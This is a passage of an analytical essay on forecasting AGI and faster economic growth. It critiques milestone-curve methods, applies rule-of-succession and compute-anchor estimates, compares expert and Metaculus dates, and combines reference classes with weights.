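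The mathematics supports him. Suppose a historian remembers one event from 50 years ago, one from 100, one from 200, one from 400, and so on. The gap between each event and the next is half the earlier event's age, so the rate of remembered events *x* years ago is 2/*x* per year. This is Korotayev's curve, with nearly the same constant, and it would appear even if important events had always happened at a steady pace. Two historians who read different books would get matching curves if both remembered in this way.

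Modis's choice of events probably adds to the effect. Nine of his 27 milestones are stages in the history of primates and early humans, including the first orangutan. Beetle biologists would have had no reason to include most of these, and their list might show no acceleration in the last fifty million years.

Modis himself wrote in 2012 that fading memories alone could explain the pattern, and he quotes the passage in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). His later answer was to start with the control of fire, which is recent enough that people are unlikely to have forgotten anything of the greatest importance since then. This helps with forgetting, but people still have to decide which remembered events count. Industrial growth has certainly accelerated, but the milestone curves are poor evidence for how regular the acceleration of change was.

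The graphs are even poorer evidence for a date. Moving the end of the curve from 2029 to 20,029 would change the time between the first complex cells and the end by less than a thousandth of 1%. The billions of years that make the graphs impressive therefore don't help determine which century the curve ends in, and the date comes almost entirely from the last few events. On Modis's list, these are 100, 50 and 5 years before 2000. The 50-year gap between the first two implies an end around 2000, and the 45-year gap between the last two implies about 2040. Korotayev (2017), in *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*, gives 2004 for a related "Panov–Diakonov singularity".

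The fitted curve can already be checked against events. After the Internet in 1995, it implies further milestones of the same importance in about 2012, 2020 and 2024, and another by the end of 2026. AI could count as one of these, but the others would still have to be identified. Korotayev himself expected no explosion and thought the date more likely marked an inflection point, after which change would gradually slow.

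### Why Modis expects a slowdown

Modis has predicted since 2002 that change would soon stop accelerating. He argued that growth in nature follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2013) says the exponential pattern would have required more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century. His *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* reports that none of the new milestones the exponential trend had implied for 2008, 2015 and 2018 had appeared.

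In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) uses 14 milestones, from fire to AI. He assumes all of them are equally important and that a milestone's importance is the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next. A shorter gap therefore means more added complexity. The last four gaps are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. He fits a bell-shaped curve to all the gaps, and AI falls almost at its peak. He dates AI to 2023, and the curve implies a gap of about 27 years after it, which puts the next milestone around 2050. The gap after that would be about 35 years.

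He suggests population growth as a possible cause. The number of people added to the world each year peaked in 1997, and his complexity curve peaks about 25 years later, which is roughly how long a newborn takes to grow up and contribute. But if AI can do research, the number of contributors can grow without waiting for people to be born and grow up.

The fit explains 98% of the variation, but the most recent gaps dominate it because the earlier values are tiny. Adding the smartphone as a milestone in 2007 would split the 28-year gap into gaps of 12 and 16 years, and the recent record would then show change speeding up sharply. Modis acknowledges that the choice of milestones is subjective and that his method is approximate.

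Modis has also changed his own dates. Modis (2022) expected the next two milestones around 2033 and 2078. He later concluded that the first had come in 2023, ten years early, and he now expects the second around 2050, 28 years earlier than before. These revisions fit poorly with his forecast that change would slow, although he was right that milestones would not begin arriving every few years.

### Counting years of failure

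A forecaster can also ignore growth and ask how long people have been trying to build AI. People usually date the start of the field to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. If nobody has yet built AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can do with their minds, researchers have been trying for 70 years without success.

Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/72 chance of AGI in the next year. But it also implies a 50% chance of success in the first year of trying. At the time of the Dartmouth workshop, it would have given a 91% chance of AGI within ten years, which was far too high.

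Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, replaced that starting point in *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021). Suppose the chance of success in the first year was 1/*c*. After *n* years of failure, the chance of success within the next *m* years is

*m*/(*n* + *m* + *c* − 1).

Setting *c* to 2 gives Laplace's rule. Davidson looked at other ambitious research goals and preferred values between 100 and 1,000, with 300 as his central value.

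| Chance in the first year | Chance in the next 10 years, after 70 failures | When the total chance reaches one half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 12.3% | 2097 |
| 1 in 100 | 5.6% | 2195 |
| 1 in 300 | 2.6% | 2395 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 3095 |

Even after seventy years of failure, the estimate still depends on the starting assumption. Those years reduce Laplace's yearly chance of success from 1 in 2 to about 1 in 70, but they reduce a starting chance of 1 in 300 only to 1 in 370.

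Years may also be the wrong unit, because many more people work on AI now than in 1956. Suppose that cumulative research effort doubles every ten years, so that the next ten years will contain as much work as the previous 70. If we measure effort in units equal to an average past year, we have seen 70 failures and are about to make 70 more attempts. If the first attempt had a 1 in 300 chance of success, the probability of success in the next decade is 16%, compared with 2.6% when we count calendar years.

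Measuring progress by computation gives a different estimate. The largest training runs grew from roughly a million operations in the late 1950s to about 5 × 10^26 in 2025, almost 21 tenfold increases. At fivefold growth a year, the next decade would bring seven more. If each tenfold increase counts as one attempt, Laplace's rule gives a 24% chance of success in that decade. With a first chance of 1 in 300, the figure is only 2%, but a forecaster who changes the meaning of an attempt this much has no good reason to keep that first chance and has to choose a new one.

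Davidson combined several such counts and reached probabilities of 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Counting only years, with his middle value, would have given about 4% for 2036. These estimates are sensible for someone who knows only that people have been trying and failing. They leave out how close the attempts came to succeeding, which in 2026 is most of what people know about AI.

### Waiting for enough computation

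The evolution anchor, at 10^41 operations, can also supply a date. The gap between 5 × 10^26 and 10^41 is a factor of 2 × 10^14. At fivefold growth a year, developers would close it in

ln(2 × 10^14)/ln 5 ≈ 20 years,

or by about 2045. If better algorithms also make each operation three times as useful every year, effective computation grows fifteenfold and the wait falls to 12 years, ending in about 2037. Both rates are close to Epoch AI's estimates for recent years.

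Fivefold growth can't last, because most of it has come from spending more money. Suppose that a training run in 2025 cost half a billion dollars and that a dollar buys 35% more computation each year. To sustain fivefold growth, spending on the largest run must grow 3.7-fold a year, reaching 1% of world output by about 2031. By 2045, one run would cost over a million times world output. If spending instead stayed at 1% of world output after reaching that level, growth in computation would fall to about 39% a year, and a run of 10^41 operations would not be possible until about 2100.

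The date then depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If they kept improving threefold a year after spending reached its limit, effective computation would still reach 10^41 by about 2043. But researchers find better algorithms partly by running larger experiments, so slower growth in computation would probably slow algorithmic progress too. The threefold estimate also comes from language models, and nobody knows whether a simulation of evolution would allow similar savings, which would amount to a factor of more than half a million over twelve years.

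### The dates side by side

Current forecasts come mostly from people's judgement about AI itself. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a survey from April and May. It counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI does arrive by then, the median year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with unusually good forecasting records. Without that assumption, the experts' figures imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), so their median year would be later.

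Forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, expect AGI much sooner than the institute's panel does. In July 2026, the site's forecasts were August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. These dates are earlier partly because the site's definitions are easier to meet, and perhaps partly because of who chooses to answer.

| Method | What is supposed to happen | Date | What the date depends on most |
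|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings in human eras (Hanson) | A faster growth mode | Overdue | Eras having similar numbers of doublings |
| Doublings including brains (Hanson) | A faster growth mode | About 2075 | Treating brain size and output as one series |
| Savings trend (Hanson) | Explosive growth | About 2155 | A trend that has reversed |
| Random length of eras (Erdil) | A faster growth mode | About 2245 | The shape of the distribution |
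| Accelerating output (Roodman) | Infinite output | 2047 | Output continuing to speed its own growth |
| Milestone curves (Korotayev) | An infinite rate of change, or a turning point | 2027 or 2029 | The last few events on each list |
| Bell-shaped curve (Modis) | A milestone smaller than AI | About 2050 | Equal importance of all milestones |
| Years of failure | AGI | 2097 or 2395 | A first-year chance of 1 in 2 or 1 in 300 |
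| Evolution's computation | A training run of 10^41 operations | 2037 to about 2100 | Spending and algorithms |
| Expert panel | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | The experts' judgement |
| Metaculus | The first general AI system | October 2032 | The forecasters' judgement and the definition |

Several of the dates lie close to 2050, but they are for different events, so they don't show that independent methods agree. Roodman's is for infinite output, Modis's is for a milestone after which change keeps slowing, and the experts' is for a kind of machine. Even if the experts are right about 2050, Roodman's curve will be wrong unless output has also exploded by then.

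A date for AGI should usually come before a date for faster growth, but Erdil pointed out that the order could be reversed. He gave a 65% chance that AI would cause the next transition, but thought that if something else caused it, the faster growth would soon produce AGI.

### Giving weight to two classes

A forecaster who can't choose between two classes can use both. If the first gives probability *P*₁ that the event has happened by some year and the second gives *P*₂, the combined probability is

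*wP*₁ + (1 − *w*)*P*₂,

where *w* is the weight on the first class. The combined median is the year when this total reaches one half.

The event here is a faster growth mode. The first reference class is an accelerating curve, simplified so that the probability of the event is spread evenly from 2027 to 2067, with the median at Roodman's 2047. The second is Erdil's preferred model.

| Weight on the accelerating curve | Combined median | Combined chance by 2050 |
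|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2047 | 58% |
| 70% | 2054 | 43% |
| 50% | 2062 | 33% |
| 30% | 2123 | 23% |
| 10% | 2206 | 13% |
| 0% | 2245 | 9% |

Reducing the accelerating curve's weight from 70% to 50% delays the median by eight years, but reducing it from 50% to 30% delays it by 61. The curve reaches 100% by 2067, so if its weight is well below a half, the combined probability can't reach 50% until Erdil's much slower model supplies the rest. The chance by 2050 falls by about ten percentage points at each of these steps, so it is a steadier number to report than the median. Averaging the two models' medians would give 2146, 84 years later than the combined median at equal weights.

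Forecasters can adjust the weights as evidence comes in. Suppose someone begins with equal weights and decides that the slow growth of recent decades was only a quarter as likely under the accelerating curve as under Erdil's model. The odds become 1 to 4, so the curve's weight falls to 20%. The combined median moves from 2062 to 2166, and the chance by 2050 falls from 33% to 18%. Faster growth than Erdil's model allows would shift weight toward the accelerating curve. The milestone curves arguably deserve no weight, because their compilers didn't set a rule beforehand for which milestones to include.

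The two reference classes are also not independent evidence, because Roodman and Erdil relied on much the same ancient population figures. One mistake in those figures could throw off both dates.
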